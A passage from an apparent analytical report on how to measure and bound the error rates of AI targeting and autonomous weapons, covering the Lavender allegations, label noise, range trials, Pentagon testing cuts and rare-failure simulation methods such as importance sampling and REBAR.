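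The miss rate is much less certain because it was estimated from only seven couriers' phones. If the software missed three of the seven, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 10% to 82%, and even that range is valid only if the seven were typical of all couriers. They were the ones the NSA had already found, and they may have belonged to the same network or shared habits that made them easier to catch. Testing on additional random phones would narrow the range for the false alarm rate but not for the miss rate.

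The assumption that random phones belonged to non-targets was probably sound. If one phone in 100,000 belonged to a courier, only 0.001% of the non-target labels would be wrong. But the result depends on which non-targets testers choose. An earlier, simpler method did much worse when the analysts limited the non-targets to phones that had stayed in Afghanistan and Pakistan, whose owners were presumably harder to tell from couriers.

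The analysts also checked how many of the 500 highest-scoring phones the agency was already monitoring. They found 21, compared with fewer than one expected by chance, and the slides present this as a sign that the method was working. It shows that some of the software's high scores matched earlier decisions about whom to monitor. Some of those decisions may have been wrong, and the check does not establish the status of the other 479 phones.

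The highest-scoring phone among those that had been to Peshawar and Lahore was one that the NSA thought belonged to Ahmed Zaidan, a journalist. The slide lists him as working for Al Jazeera and as a member of al-Qaeda and the Muslim Brotherhood, but he has denied being a member of either group. A reporter who travels to meet militants may well have phone records like a courier's. If the NSA's label was wrong, the agency would have counted a false positive as a success in its test. The slides do not show that the United States attacked anyone because of a score.

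### Lavender

The best-known error rate for an AI system used in targeting comes from *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation into the war in Gaza for the magazines +972 and Local Call, which drew on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They said that the Lavender program had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that the army knew the program made "errors" in about 10% of cases. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each person before approving a bombing, mainly to check that the target was male.

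Of the 37,000 people flagged, 10%, or 3,700, were flagged wrongly. The 10% is a share of the people flagged, so it is not a false positive rate. If the program had screened all of Gaza's roughly 2.2 million inhabitants, 3,700 errors would be a false positive rate of about 0.17%.

The Israeli news site Ynetnews reported that an intelligence unit checked a random selection of the program's predictions and concluded that it was 90% accurate, and that the military then approved its extensive use. Random sampling is a sensible way to estimate the share of wrong flags. If the unit checked 300 names and found 30 errors, for example, the true share would probably be between 7% and 14%, or about 2,500 to 5,200 of the 37,000 people.

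It is harder to know whether the checkers could recognise an error. The American news site Common Dreams quotes the investigation as saying that the wrongly marked people "were not members of the Hamas military wing at all". The unit would have had to judge this from intelligence records, perhaps including some the program had used. If a militant's phone had passed to someone else and the records did not show it, the program and the checker could both mistake the new owner for the militant, and the error would count as correct in the sample. A check made early in a war may also be out of date a few months later.

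The Israeli military (IDF) disputes this account. It told The Guardian that it does not use AI to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of confirmed operatives who could be attacked. The IDF also said that analysts must independently verify each target, but it did not give an error rate in its statement.

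*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, notes that outsiders cannot fully check the reports without access to the military's systems. The 10% figure is therefore an allegation about one sample. An error rate is still needed despite the denial, because a database of suspected operatives can also contain the wrong people. An independent review would need the sampled names, the evidence behind each label and the number of errors that analysts caught before an attack.

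### When the labels are wrong

An army could probably collect the 30,000 or so images of non-targets needed to show a false positive rate below 0.01%, but it would struggle to label them accurately enough. Let *f* and *m* again be the true false positive and miss rates, and let *e* be the share of images labelled "civilian" that really show soldiers. If the classifier treats the mislabelled soldiers like any others, the test will show a false positive rate of:

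*f*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *m*)*e*

With 1% of the labels wrong and a miss rate of 10%, the results would be:

| True false positive rate | Rate shown by the test |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90% |
| 0.01% | 0.91% |
| 0.1% | 1.00% |
| 1% | 1.89% |

Testers can't distinguish a classifier that wrongly flags 0.01% of civilians from one that never flags a civilian, because almost all of the apparent errors are correctly flagged soldiers who were mislabelled as civilians. Testers could subtract the effect of the bad labels if they knew exactly how many there were. But if they estimated that 1% of the labels were wrong when the real share was 0.99%, their result would be off by almost 0.01 percentage points, about as much as the rate they were trying to measure.

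If a civilian in a test image is wrongly labelled as a soldier and the classifier flags that person, the test counts the mistake as a correct detection. The classifier is especially likely to make this mistake if the same people labelled the training images, since it may have learned their errors. A lower measured error rate could then mean only that the classifier had become better at copying the labellers.

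A label error rate of 1% is not unusually high. Liu and colleagues knew where they had placed their vehicles and employed 14 labellers and two inspectors for about four months. But when they labelled two versions of the same radar data separately, they got 97,375 images in one and 96,949 in the other, a difference of about 0.4%. They also blame noisy labels for some of the detectors' lower scores. *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (2026) found recording and labelling faults that made detectors perform worse even when the training and test images came from the same collection.

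Some developers now publish their label corrections. *SULAND v2* (2026), a revised collection of landmine images, includes the old labels, the new ones and a record of the audit of individual images. Other researchers can use these to check whether the corrections change a detector's score.

Testers can measure a low false positive rate by rechecking only the images that the classifier flags as showing soldiers. Suppose a million images are labelled "civilian", 1% of them wrongly, and the classifier has a true false positive rate of 0.01% and a miss rate of 10%. It will flag about 9,100 of these images, of which 9,000 show soldiers and about 100 show civilians. If experts recheck the flagged images and get 1% of them wrong, they will report about 190 false positives, or 0.019%. That is nearly twice the true rate, but far closer to it than the 0.91% that the original labels would give. The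 experts would also have to recheck the flagged images labelled "soldier", because any civilians among them would otherwise count as correct detections.

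## Live trials on test ranges

On a test range, testers know who is playing a civilian because they assigned the roles. This avoids most of the labelling errors that affect stored images. A live trial can also test the decision to engage and the weapon's effect, which stored images cannot. But testers cannot fire live weapons at volunteers, so each trial replaces part of the attack with something safer. Trials are also slow and expensive, and a weapon may get only a few dozen.

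### From first flights to mock battles

Developmental testing comes first, to find out whether a design works and what makes it fail. Developers expect to change the system as a result. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends breaking a system into parts, such as sensors, perception, planning and control, and testing in repeated rounds. A drone's software might first fly a simulated aircraft, then a real one without weapons, and finally an armed one.

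The guidebook's methods include surrogate platforms, which are other vehicles that run the same software. Testers usually use them because they are cheaper or safer to crash. The results may not carry over to the real system. For example, a slow quadcopter running the software of a fast attack drone has more time to observe each person than the drone would.

In operational testing, soldiers use the complete weapon on a mock mission. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) tells testers to measure how often a system performs its tasks correctly, how often it performs "unintended tasks", and whether its users can recognise and react to unexpected behaviour. Testers must also try the software on data that its developers have never seen. The manual doesn't specify how many unintended tasks are too many or how many trials to run.

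The manual also excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, until test procedures for them mature. It covers a drone that recognises vehicles with an ordinary trained classifier, but not a language model that assigns targets to drones. Directive 3000.09 would still require testing if the language model were part of an autonomous weapon, but testers would have less guidance.

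Range safety rules limit how many trials testers can run in a day. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) argues that these rules should account for the different risk to human life when a vehicle has no crew. Looser rules make sense for unarmed flights over empty ground but are harder to justify for live firing, where the main danger is to people outside the vehicle.

### Stand-ins for weapons and civilians

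Testers can run a whole mission with an unarmed drone. When the software sends the signal to fire, a recorder logs it and the drone turns away, so real people can play the civilians. To test the weapon itself, testers use dummy munitions, which have the right weight and shape but no explosive, or fire live ones near mannequins.

| Kind of trial | What it tests | What it leaves untested |
|---|---|---|
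| Unarmed drone with actors | Detection, classification and the decision to engage | The end of the attack and where the weapon lands |
| Dummy weapon with mannequins | The weapon's flight and accuracy | Blast, fragments and human behaviour |
| Live weapon with mannequins | Accuracy, blast and fragments | Human behaviour |

Live trials can miss important events at the end of an attack. If a drone dives at 50 metres per second and range rules make it turn away 100 metres from an actor, the trial omits the last two seconds before impact. A soldier might surrender in that time, or a child might run into the street, and the trial can't show whether the drone would break off the attack.

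Actors also know that the drone is harmless, so they are less likely to panic or hide behind one another than people who expect to die. If the actors are all healthy adults following a script, the trial includes nobody who is limping or carrying a child. Testers can hire a wider range of people and let them improvise, but they can't reproduce real fear.

Mannequins can make a weapon look safer than it is. A mannequin at the same temperature as its surroundings may barely show up on a thermal camera. Suppose a drone detects 95% of real people but only 20% of mannequins, and wrongly attacks 1% of the civilians it detects, whether they are real or mannequins. It will attack 0.2% of the civilian mannequins in the trial, but in a war it would attack 0.95% of the civilians it came across, which is nearly five times the rate. Heating the mannequins helps, but testers should also report how many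 the drone detected and calculate the error rate from those alone.

Since no trial covers a complete attack on a real person, testers have to add up the risks from different kinds of trial. Suppose 300 unarmed runs produce no decision to attack a civilian, and 100 dummy shots at correct targets all land clear of nearby mannequins. To be 95% confident in the total, testers can calculate each upper bound at 97.5% confidence. The bounds are 1.2% for the decision and 3.6% for the shot, which is higher because there were only 100 shots. The chance of a wrongful engagement on a mission with one attack is therefore at most about 4.8%, with three-quarters of that bound coming from the shot trials.

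### Choosing a few dozen trials

Experimental design is a way of choosing trials so that a small number can show which conditions make a weapon perform worse. Suppose testers want to examine six factors:

- daylight or dusk
- open ground or streets
- short or long range
- few or many bystanders
- a clear or jammed radio link
- still or moving targets

Six test conditions with two settings each can combine in 64 ways. Testers can run 32 of these combinations, chosen so that each setting appears in 16 trials.

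To measure the effect of dusk, testers compare the 16 trials at dusk with the 16 in daylight. The other five factors largely cancel out because their settings are equally common in both groups. The same 32 trials can be split 16 and 16 to measure each of those factors too. If testers changed one factor at a time, they would need 16 trials in standard conditions and 16 more for each of the six factors, or 112 altogether.

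If testers leave out half the combinations in the usual pattern, they can't separate the joint effect of any two factors from the joint effect of the other four. They normally assume that the four-factor effect is small. They should also run the trials in random order where they can. If all the dusk trials took place in the last week and the camera had gradually become dirty, testers could mistake the effect of the dirt for an effect of dusk.

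The method works best for quantities that testers can measure on a scale. Suppose a drone recognises civilians at an average distance of 400 metres in daylight and 300 metres at dusk, with a standard deviation of 60 metres between trials. The margin of error on the difference is a little over 40 metres, so the 100-metre drop is unlikely to be due to chance, and the developers know what to improve.

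The trials give much less information about rare errors. If a weapon wrongly attacks in 1% of daylight trials and 5% of dusk trials, there is a 37% chance that the 32 trials will contain no wrongful attacks, and the testers would then see no difference between day and dusk.

The Department of Defense guidebook recommends statistical methods of this kind and calls test adequacy and coverage the most important challenge they address. Coverage is the range of conditions the trials include. A design can have excellent coverage and still have far too few trials to show that errors are rare.

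### What 40 clean trials can show

Suppose a weapon completes 40 independent trials, each with a civilian present, without a wrongful engagement. The zero-failure calculation gives an upper confidence bound of:

1 − 0.05^(1/40) = 0.072, or about 7%

A weapon with a 7.2% error rate would make about 36 wrongful engagements in 500 similar missions. A weapon with a 2% error rate would have a 45% chance of completing 40 trials without an error.

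The bound is much higher for any single set of conditions. If the 40 trials cover eight conditions with five trials each, the bound for each condition is 45%. If only 20 of the trials included a civilian, the bound on the error rate per mission with a civilian present is about 14%, because that error could not occur in the other 20.

A "clean" trial also needs a strict definition. Range officers can stop a run that becomes dangerous. If they stopped three of the 40 runs while the drone was diving at an actor, the drone would have avoided wrongful engagements only because the officers intervened. Counting those three runs as errors raises the bound from 7% to about 18%. Some systems have runtime assurance, a separate monitor that takes control when the main software breaks set limits. Testers can leave the monitor's interventions out of the error count if the version issued to troops will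 have the same monitor.

Testers may try to learn more from 40 trials by measuring how close the weapon came to an error. Suppose a classifier's scores for civilians average three standard deviations below the threshold for an attack. If the scores follow a bell curve, about one civilian in 740 would score above the threshold. With a curve of the same average and spread but fatter tails, such as Student's t with four degrees of freedom, about one in 150 would. Forty scores are too few to tell the two curves apart reliably.

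A more dependable approach is to find the hardest conditions and concentrate on them. With 100 trials, testers could use 32 for a designed experiment and the other 68 for the worst combination it identified, such as crowded streets at dusk. If the system completes all 68 without a failure, the upper bound on its failure rate for that combination is about 4.3%. The same bound applies to the other conditions if they are easier, but testers may have picked the wrong combination based on only 32 trials.

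### Independent testing in the United States

The American armed services run operational tests on their own weapons. In 1983 Congress created a separate Pentagon office, the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, to oversee that testing. In May 2025 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office cut from 126 civilian posts, 106 of them filled, to 30, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). Hegseth expected the changes to save $300 million a year and wrote that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions".

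The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the results in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), published in June. The number of posts had risen to 45 by January 2026, but the recovery was uneven. The cyber programme had nine of its former ten posts, air warfare six of 14 and land warfare five of 19. The number of weapon programmes under the testing office's oversight fell from 265 in the 2024 financial year to 173 in 2025. The office removed some programmes after they completed testing, were cancelled or were merged, and others because it decided they no longer needed its oversight.

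The office oversees few of the Pentagon's fast-track efforts, which skip some of the usual steps to get new equipment to troops sooner. In February 2026 it oversaw 15 of roughly 110, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). The law that defines the office's role doesn't explicitly include the fast-track route, and staff told GAO that the services could use it to avoid some operational and live-fire tests. The services may have tested the other 95 or so efforts themselves, and many of those are not autonomous weapons, but their developers and testers face less independent scrutiny.

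Some of the lost expertise matters especially for autonomous weapons. Staff pointed to gaps in electronic warfare expertise, which covers the jamming and deception that could lead a drone to the wrong target. The reorganisation also closed the directorate that handled emerging technologies, less than six months after the office issued its manual on testing AI. GAO concluded that troops were more likely to receive weapons with undocumented faults, though Military Times notes that GAO did not confirm any case of this happening.

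The public also now has a harder time finding out how many trials a weapon completed and how many it failed. The office reports annually to Congress on the progress and problems of major weapon programmes. In August 2026 a letter published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026) raised concerns that these reports had recently disappeared from the testing office's website.

### The October report on AI projects

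GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, examines whether the Pentagon follows its own principles for the responsible use of AI. The Pentagon's Responsible AI Division is supposed to speed up AI adoption by building trust through "rigorous assessment, test and evaluation, and monitoring". By February 2026 the division had filled only three of its ten authorised posts, and the Pentagon was unlikely to fill the others, according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). That month the Pentagon counted 378 uses of AI.

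GAO also surveyed ten parts of the department about one AI project each. The projects included automatic target recognition. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) gives these results:

| Answer | Projects out of 10 |
|---|---|
| The office had identified operational risks | 6 |
| No requirements matched the Pentagon's Responsible AI principles | 4 |
| The respondent did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment | 3 |

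Identifying a risk can be a sign of careful testing, so the six that reported risks may have been better managed than the four that reported none. The answers about monitoring are more worrying, because without monitoring, the users of a weapon that entered service after only 40 error-free trials may never learn its true error rate.

GAO warned that ten projects can't represent the whole department. Some were at an early stage, and the survey took place in the summer of 2025, so practices may have changed. The questions mostly concerned management, and a project could follow every principle and still run too few trials to support a claim that wrongful engagements are rare. The Pentagon agreed with GAO's recommendations to address the staff shortage and define the role of its council on responsible AI, but had not carried them out by 22 October, a GAO representative told NPR.

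### The argument over speed

Hegseth argues that delay is dangerous too. In a November 2025 speech quoted by Military Times, he said, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." On this view, soldiers are safer with an imperfect weapon now than with a thoroughly tested one that arrives too late. In January 2026 he applied the same reasoning to AI, saying that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the impacts of imperfect alignment".

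The argument against long trials has some force for autonomous weapons. An enemy may change its jamming methods within weeks, so a drone that spends five months completing 2,995 trials could be out of date before it reaches the front. But the argument is weaker when the people who bear the risk differ from those who benefit. Soldiers may accept an unreliable drone to get it sooner, but civilians near its targets have no say in that choice.

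GAO argues that more testing need not slow delivery. Its *Weapon Systems Testing* (December 2025) noted that problems discovered during testing had contributed to delays, and recommended involving testers earlier. It also called for repeated testing, regular feedback from troops and digital twins, which are virtual copies of a system. Leading companies use such methods to bring complex products to market quickly. The Pentagon agreed with seven of the 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one. GAO's 2026 assessment of weapon programmes found that the Pentagon still struggled to deliver technology quickly, although it was using the fast-track route more.

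In *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, Steckler (2026), a former Army aviation officer, argues that the military will use AI systems widely only if it trusts them, and that deep cuts to the Pentagon's testing capacity could discourage their use and endanger soldiers. Steckler wants the Pentagon to modernise testing by investing in better test environments and in teams that try to make systems fail.

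Earlier and more frequent testing should help developers find common faults sooner, which would suit both Hegseth and GAO. It is less useful for showing that wrongful engagements are rare, because results from early versions apply only partly to the version that troops receive. To show this, even a programme that tests continuously would need a long series of trials on the final software or strong evidence from outside the range.

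## Simulation and the search for rare failures

A computer can simulate thousands of missions overnight without endangering anyone, so simulation is an obvious way to get evidence that a test range can't supply. Measuring an error rate of one in a million to within about 10%, however, takes about 100 million random runs. Statistical shortcuts can cut that number by a factor of 1,000 or more, but they don't correct the simulator's own errors, which may be much larger than the rate testers are trying to measure.

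### Random simulation

In the simplest method, known as Monte Carlo simulation, a computer draws each mission at random, including the weather, the streets and the people in them. It runs the weapon's software through the mission and records any wrongful engagement. If the true rate is *p*, chance typically throws the estimate from *n* runs off by a fraction of about:

1 / √(*np*)

To estimate a failure rate with a relative standard error of 10%, testers need enough runs to expect 100 failures. If the system fails once in a million runs on average, they need 100 million runs. This gives them about a two-in-three chance of an estimate within 10% of the true rate. For a 95% chance, they would need about 384 million runs.

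Detailed simulations are slow. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) needed about 26 hours to simulate 2,000 runs of a commercial self-driving truck, or 47 seconds per run. At that speed, 100 million runs would take one machine about 150 years. A thousand machines could finish in 55 days, but developers might update the software before then.

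### Importance sampling

Most random runs are uneventful. Importance sampling makes dangerous scenes more common in the simulation than in reality, then corrects for the exaggeration. Each run gets a weight *w*, which is the probability of its scene in reality divided by its probability in the simulation. With *y* equal to 1 for a run that ends in a failure and 0 for any other, the estimated failure rate is:

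(*w*₁*y*₁ + *w*₂*y*₂ + … + *wₙyₙ*) / *n*

Suppose a weapon makes wrongful attacks only when it meets a man carrying a long tool at dusk. It meets such a man on one mission in 10,000 and attacks him 1% of the time, so the true rate is one wrongful attack in a million missions. Testers put the man in half of their simulated missions and give each of those runs a weight of 0.0002 to correct for this. In 20,000 runs they should see about 100 wrongful attacks, which count as 0.02 of an attack after weighting. The estimate is therefore one in a million, and it is as accurate as the result of 100 million random runs.

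The method can fail badly if testers make the wrong scenes common. Suppose the weapon also attacks 1% of people on crutches, whom it meets on one mission in 1,000. The testers didn't think of crutches, and their simulation includes people on crutches in only one run in 100,000.

| Scene | Share of real missions | Share of simulated missions | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man with a long tool at dusk | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 2 | 0.0002 |
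| Person on crutches | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 100 |

The true rate is now 11 in a million. But there is a 99.8% chance that none of the 20,000 runs will include an attack on a person on crutches, in which case the testers will report about one in a million. They could not tell from their results that this estimate is too low, because the 100 attacks they did see give a small margin of error. If one attack on a person on crutches did occur, its weight of 100 would raise the estimate to about one in 200. The method gives the right answer on average over many repetitions, but any single result is likely to be far too low.

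Testers can reduce this problem by drawing half their runs from the ordinary mix of missions. No run's weight can then exceed 2, so one run can't dominate the result. They would still need about 200,000 runs to expect a single attack on a person on crutches.

Some newer methods adjust the sampling as they go. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) describes one that spreads its runs over several groups of dangerous conditions. In numerical examples, it accurately estimated failure rates from one in 100 to one in 100,000. Such methods rely less on testers' guesses, but early runs must still land close enough to a group of failures for the method to detect it.

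### A result from driverless cars

The best-known demonstration comes from Mcity, the University of Michigan's test site for driverless cars. In 2023, researchers there used machine learning to choose when simulated cars should make dangerous moves around a real automated car on a track. They reported that this made testing between 1,000 and 100,000 times faster. A test that needed 100 million random runs would then need between 1,000 and 100,000 runs.

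Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, explain how a later version chooses its moves. (This is Henry Liu's group in Michigan, not the group that collected the radar images.) At each moment, the program multiplies the probability of each move a nearby car might make by the chance that it would cause a crash, then adds up the results for each car. The car with the highest total becomes the challenger and makes dangerous moves more often, while the others drive normally. Changing only one car, and only at critical moments, keeps the weights manageable. A run's weight is the product of a ratio for every step, so changing every car's behaviour throughout a long drive could let a few runs dominate the estimate.

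The program estimates the chance of a crash by using a model of a human driver in place of the car under test. This works less well if the driverless car makes mistakes that people don't, because the program won't increase the frequency of the scenes that cause those mistakes. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which over 90% of driverless-car crashes involved no unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. A weapon's classifier may also fail in scenes that a soldier would find easy.

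*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of Autoware.Universe, a free driving program, in about 3,500 simulated laps of the Mcity site. The program crashed about three times per 1,000 miles, around 1,000 times the human rate. The laps also exposed a fault that froze the car in a roundabout when another vehicle was in a particular position, and the developers fixed it.

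Ordinary random simulation would also have found crashes that frequent, after about 330 miles on average. The result shows that the procedure works on a complete driving program, but it is weak evidence about how accurately it would measure a very low rate.

The tests also bypassed the car's perception software and gave the driving program the true positions of nearby vehicles. Testing a weapon this way would leave out detection and classification, where many wrongful engagements are likely to begin. Testers must also know how often each scene occurs in reality to calculate the weights. Traffic records provide this information for Michigan, but no equivalent records exist for a future war.

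### Splitting a failure into stages

Splitting breaks a rare failure into less rare steps without changing their probabilities. For example, a drone might attack when its classifier's score for a person stays above a threshold for several seconds. Testers choose a series of lower scores as intermediate levels. They simulate many missions, save the exact state of each one that reaches the lowest level, and restart copies from those states with new random events. They repeat this at each level up to the attack. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Network Resilience Assessment and Control* (2026) gives the estimated probability of failure as the product of the fractions of runs that reach each next level.

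If six stages each have a probability of 0.1, the product is one in a million. With *K* equally likely stages, *n* runs per stage and a probability *s* of passing each stage, the typical error is a fraction of about:

√(*K*(1 − *s*) / (*ns*))

To keep this at 10%, testers need 5,400 runs per stage, or about 32,000 in all.

| Stages | Probability of each | Total runs for a 10% error |
|---|---|---|
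| 1 | 1 in 1 million | 100 million |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 | about 400,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 100 | about 89,000 |
| 6 | 1 in 10 | about 32,000 |

These totals are calculated as if the runs were independent, but restarted copies are not. If only five missions reach the second level, every later run descends from those five and may share their peculiarities. *A Taxonomy of Distance Metrics for Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (2026) notes that efficiency also depends strongly on where testers place the levels. If testers measured progress by the drone's distance from a civilian, they would spend most of their runs on close approaches and learn little about mistakes made at long range.

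Splitting suits failures that develop through a series of chance events, such as a gust of wind followed by a lost signal. It helps little if the outcome is settled at the start. If the classifier is certain to misidentify a man carrying a long pipe, restarting the simulated mission halfway through won't change the result.

### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing finds failures without estimating how often they happen. A learning program chooses the disturbances in a simulation, such as errors in a sensor's readings, and receives a reward for causing a failure. The reward is larger when the disturbances are more probable, so the program learns to look for the most likely disturbances that cause a failure. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) used the method to find near mid-air collisions in simulations of a prototype collision-avoidance system for aircraft.

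Warner and colleagues applied the search method to the self-driving truck in a scene where the truck and another vehicle came together on a highway. The program added errors to the truck's reading of the other vehicle's position. They then tried a second search method based on diffusion models, the technique behind many image generators.

| Method | Runs | Share ending in a collision |
|---|---|---|
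| Random simulation | 2,000 | 0% |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% |
| Diffusion-based search | 300 | 3.1% |

The truck's software was the same in every row, so the 94.6% measures how good the program became at causing collisions. Only the random runs give a bound on the collision rate, about 0.15%, and that bound applies to an artificial level of sensor error. Warner and colleagues set the errors to the maximum a sensor would be allowed to make, rather than measuring the errors of a real sensor.

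The collisions from adaptive stress testing all followed a similar pattern. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) describes this as a general drawback of methods that search for individual failures. The diffusion-based search found nine collisions, which were more varied and more probable. In four, the truck could not have braked hard enough to avoid the crash. The planning software was at fault in the other five.

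Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020) point out in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* that once the most likely failure is found, no other single failure can be more likely. But there may be a great many other failures, and their combined probability can be much higher. If the most likely sequence of events leading to a wrongful attack has a probability of one in a billion, and 10,000 other sequences are each half as likely, the total probability is about five in a million. The search may also settle on a failure that isn't the most likely one.

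The method is most useful during development, when engineers can fix the faults it finds and keep the scenes as tests for later versions. One variant searches for failures that occur in one system but not in another, which would help after a weapon's software update. Finding no such failures would be encouraging but would not give officials an error rate.

### REBAR

*REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation benchmark for military autonomy, with funding from DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. The benchmark is meant to turn broad ethical principles into results that a computer can calculate. It starts with five principles from a Pentagon advisory board, which recommended that AI be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable.

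They break these down into 43 key attributes, such as object detection, and then into 121 behaviours, such as detecting objects relevant to the task. The lowest level has 135 observables, which software can check in the records of a simulated mission. One observable might be whether the drone detected a particular vehicle. In one example, the drone passes if it detects the vehicle in at least half of the video frames where the vehicle is in view.

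A language model turns a written description of a mission into settings for the simulator, and other software generates thousands of variations. Testers can feed the drone's software either simulated camera images or the true identity and position of each object. Comparing the results helps them tell perception errors from reasoning errors.

In the paper's example, each observable also has a difficulty from 10 to 100, based on factors such as rain, fog, daylight and altitude. The overall difficulty is that of the easiest factor. This rule avoids giving too much credit for successes, because a drone that copes with fog on a dry day hasn't shown that it can cope with rain. But it makes failures hard to interpret. A flight at the greatest height in the thickest fog, with no rain, has a difficulty of 10, so a failure there would look like failure on an easy test.

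Diller and colleagues tried the benchmark on a small drone searching for military targets such as a mobile radar. They ran 215 configurations, varying the direction of approach, how well the target was hidden, how many civilians were nearby, and how close they were. The drone was good at recognising objects and usually completed its task, but it often marked targets when bystanders were close. This happened even in configurations with low difficulty scores, and Diller and colleagues conclude that the drone should not operate where civilians are likely to be present.

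A test that only measured task success would have missed this useful warning. But a human or another program might reject a bad mark before any attack. The 215 configurations also don't reflect how often each situation would occur in a war, so the share of bad marks isn't an estimate of the error rate in use.

### Why a higher REBAR score can mean more failures

REBAR gives each key attribute a score, which is the difficulty of the easiest observable the drone passed, and a "confidence", which is the share of observables it passed. Diller and colleagues illustrate this with two runs and three observables. The last column applies the same rules to a run that also fails the medium observable.

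| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Worse run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy item (difficulty 30) | pass | fail | fail |
| Medium item (difficulty 50) | pass | pass | fail |
| Hard item (difficulty 80) | pass | pass | pass |
| Score | 30 | 50 | 80 |
| Confidence | 100% | 66% | 33% |

The score leaves out failed items, so failing the easy item raises it from 30 to 50. The paper reports the average of its two runs as a score of 40 with 83% confidence. An official who compared drones by score alone could choose one that always fails the easy item and averages 50 over one that never fails and averages 30.

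The two figures are meant to be read together, which reduces this problem. But REBAR's "confidence" is a pass rate, not the confidence level of a statistical test. A drone that passes five items out of six gets 83% whether testers ran two missions or 20,000, so the figure doesn't measure how much chance might have affected it.

The pass rate also weights all items equally. If a drone passed every observable except one about bystanders, and each counted once, its overall confidence would be over 99%. However, REBAR also reports each key attribute separately, which revealed the bystander problem.

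A better measure for approving a weapon, using the same mission records, would be the proportion of missions on which the drone marked a target too close to a bystander, among those on which it had the opportunity. Testers could then calculate an upper confidence bound on that proportion. If the drone made no such mistake in 215 independent missions, the bound would be about 1.4%. The bound would apply to the simulated drone in the simulated town, and someone would still have to show that both resembled the real ones.

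### Checking a simulator against reality

The Department of Defense's *Modeling and Simulation for Test and Evaluation Guidebook* (2025) divides the assessment of a simulator into three steps. Verification checks that the simulator does what its designers intended. Validation compares its results with the real world. Accreditation is an official decision that it is good enough for a specific use, so approval for studying a drone's flight path would not cover studying the drone's ability to recognise civilians.

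To validate a simulator, testers run missions on a range and recreate them in the simulator. They can then compare how far away the drone first detects each person, the classifier's score and whether the drone decides to attack. The department's rules for operational tests, in *Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation for Operational Test and Evaluation* (2024), require the live and simulated conditions to match and enough live data to compare them properly. The rules also forbid testers from validating a simulator with the data they used to build or adjust it.

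The Michigan simulator shows why that last rule matters. With only simulated human drivers on the road, it produced 2.93 crashes per million miles, close to the 3.00 in real crash records. Liu and colleagues had adjusted the simulated drivers' mistakes to reproduce real crash patterns, so the match would be stronger evidence if it came from a town whose records were not used in the adjustment.

A comparison based on few live trials can miss a large error in the simulator. Suppose a simulated drone misses 5% of people, while the real one misses 15%. With 20 live trials, a standard statistical test would fail to detect the difference about 65% of the time. Testers might then report no significant difference, which would be true but wouldn't show that the simulator is accurate. Their report would be more informative if it gave the largest difference consistent with the trials.

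Validation can also take years. The Pentagon needed a simulator to finish testing the F-35 fighter. Its operational test office, DOT&E, said the only other adequate venue was combat against a comparably advanced enemy. In 2020, the simulator was more than three years late. In 2022, DOT&E was still waiting for the 64 simulated trials it required and warned that validation could cause more delay. The Air Force's test centre, AFOTEC, accredited the simulator in 2023, and crews completed the last trial that September.

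Those 64 trials examined how well the jet fights. They may be plenty for that, but they are too few to show that an error is rare. The simulated jet also has to be updated after accreditation to match the real one's software. In its report for 2025, DOT&E objected that the programme had ordered only one further version of the simulated jet to follow the 2026 software release.

### The floor set by simulator error

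More runs reduce the effect of chance but not the simulator's own error. The department's rules call this error systematic uncertainty and note that it is "independent of the number of samples". Suppose a simulator leaves out the glare of low sun on wet roads, which causes one wrongful attack per 10,000 real missions. After 100 million runs, the simulator might show a rate of one in a million when the true rate is about 101 in a million. Another 100 million runs would make the simulated rate more precise but would still miss the attacks caused by glare.

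Testers can put a limit on this error by running the same missions live and in simulation. The real weapon's error rate can't exceed the simulated rate plus the share of missions on which the real weapon errs and the simulated one doesn't. If 300 paired missions produce no such disagreement, that share could still be as high as 1% at 95% confidence. The tests would then support a claim of about 1% for the real weapon, whether the simulated rate was one in 10,000 or one in a million.

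To lower this floor to 0.1%, testers would need 2,995 paired missions without a disagreement, the same number of live trials they would need without a simulator. Importance sampling and splitting don't help, because they make the simulated rate more precise but don't change its difference from reality.

Testers can extrapolate more reliably where they understand the physics. The department's rules allow them to use physical laws to extend live results to untested conditions if they estimate the uncertainty. A few dozen shots and a sound model of flight may be enough to predict where a shell will land in a stronger wind. No such law describes how a classifier behaves, so a simulator can predict the weapon's flight more reliably than its choice of target.

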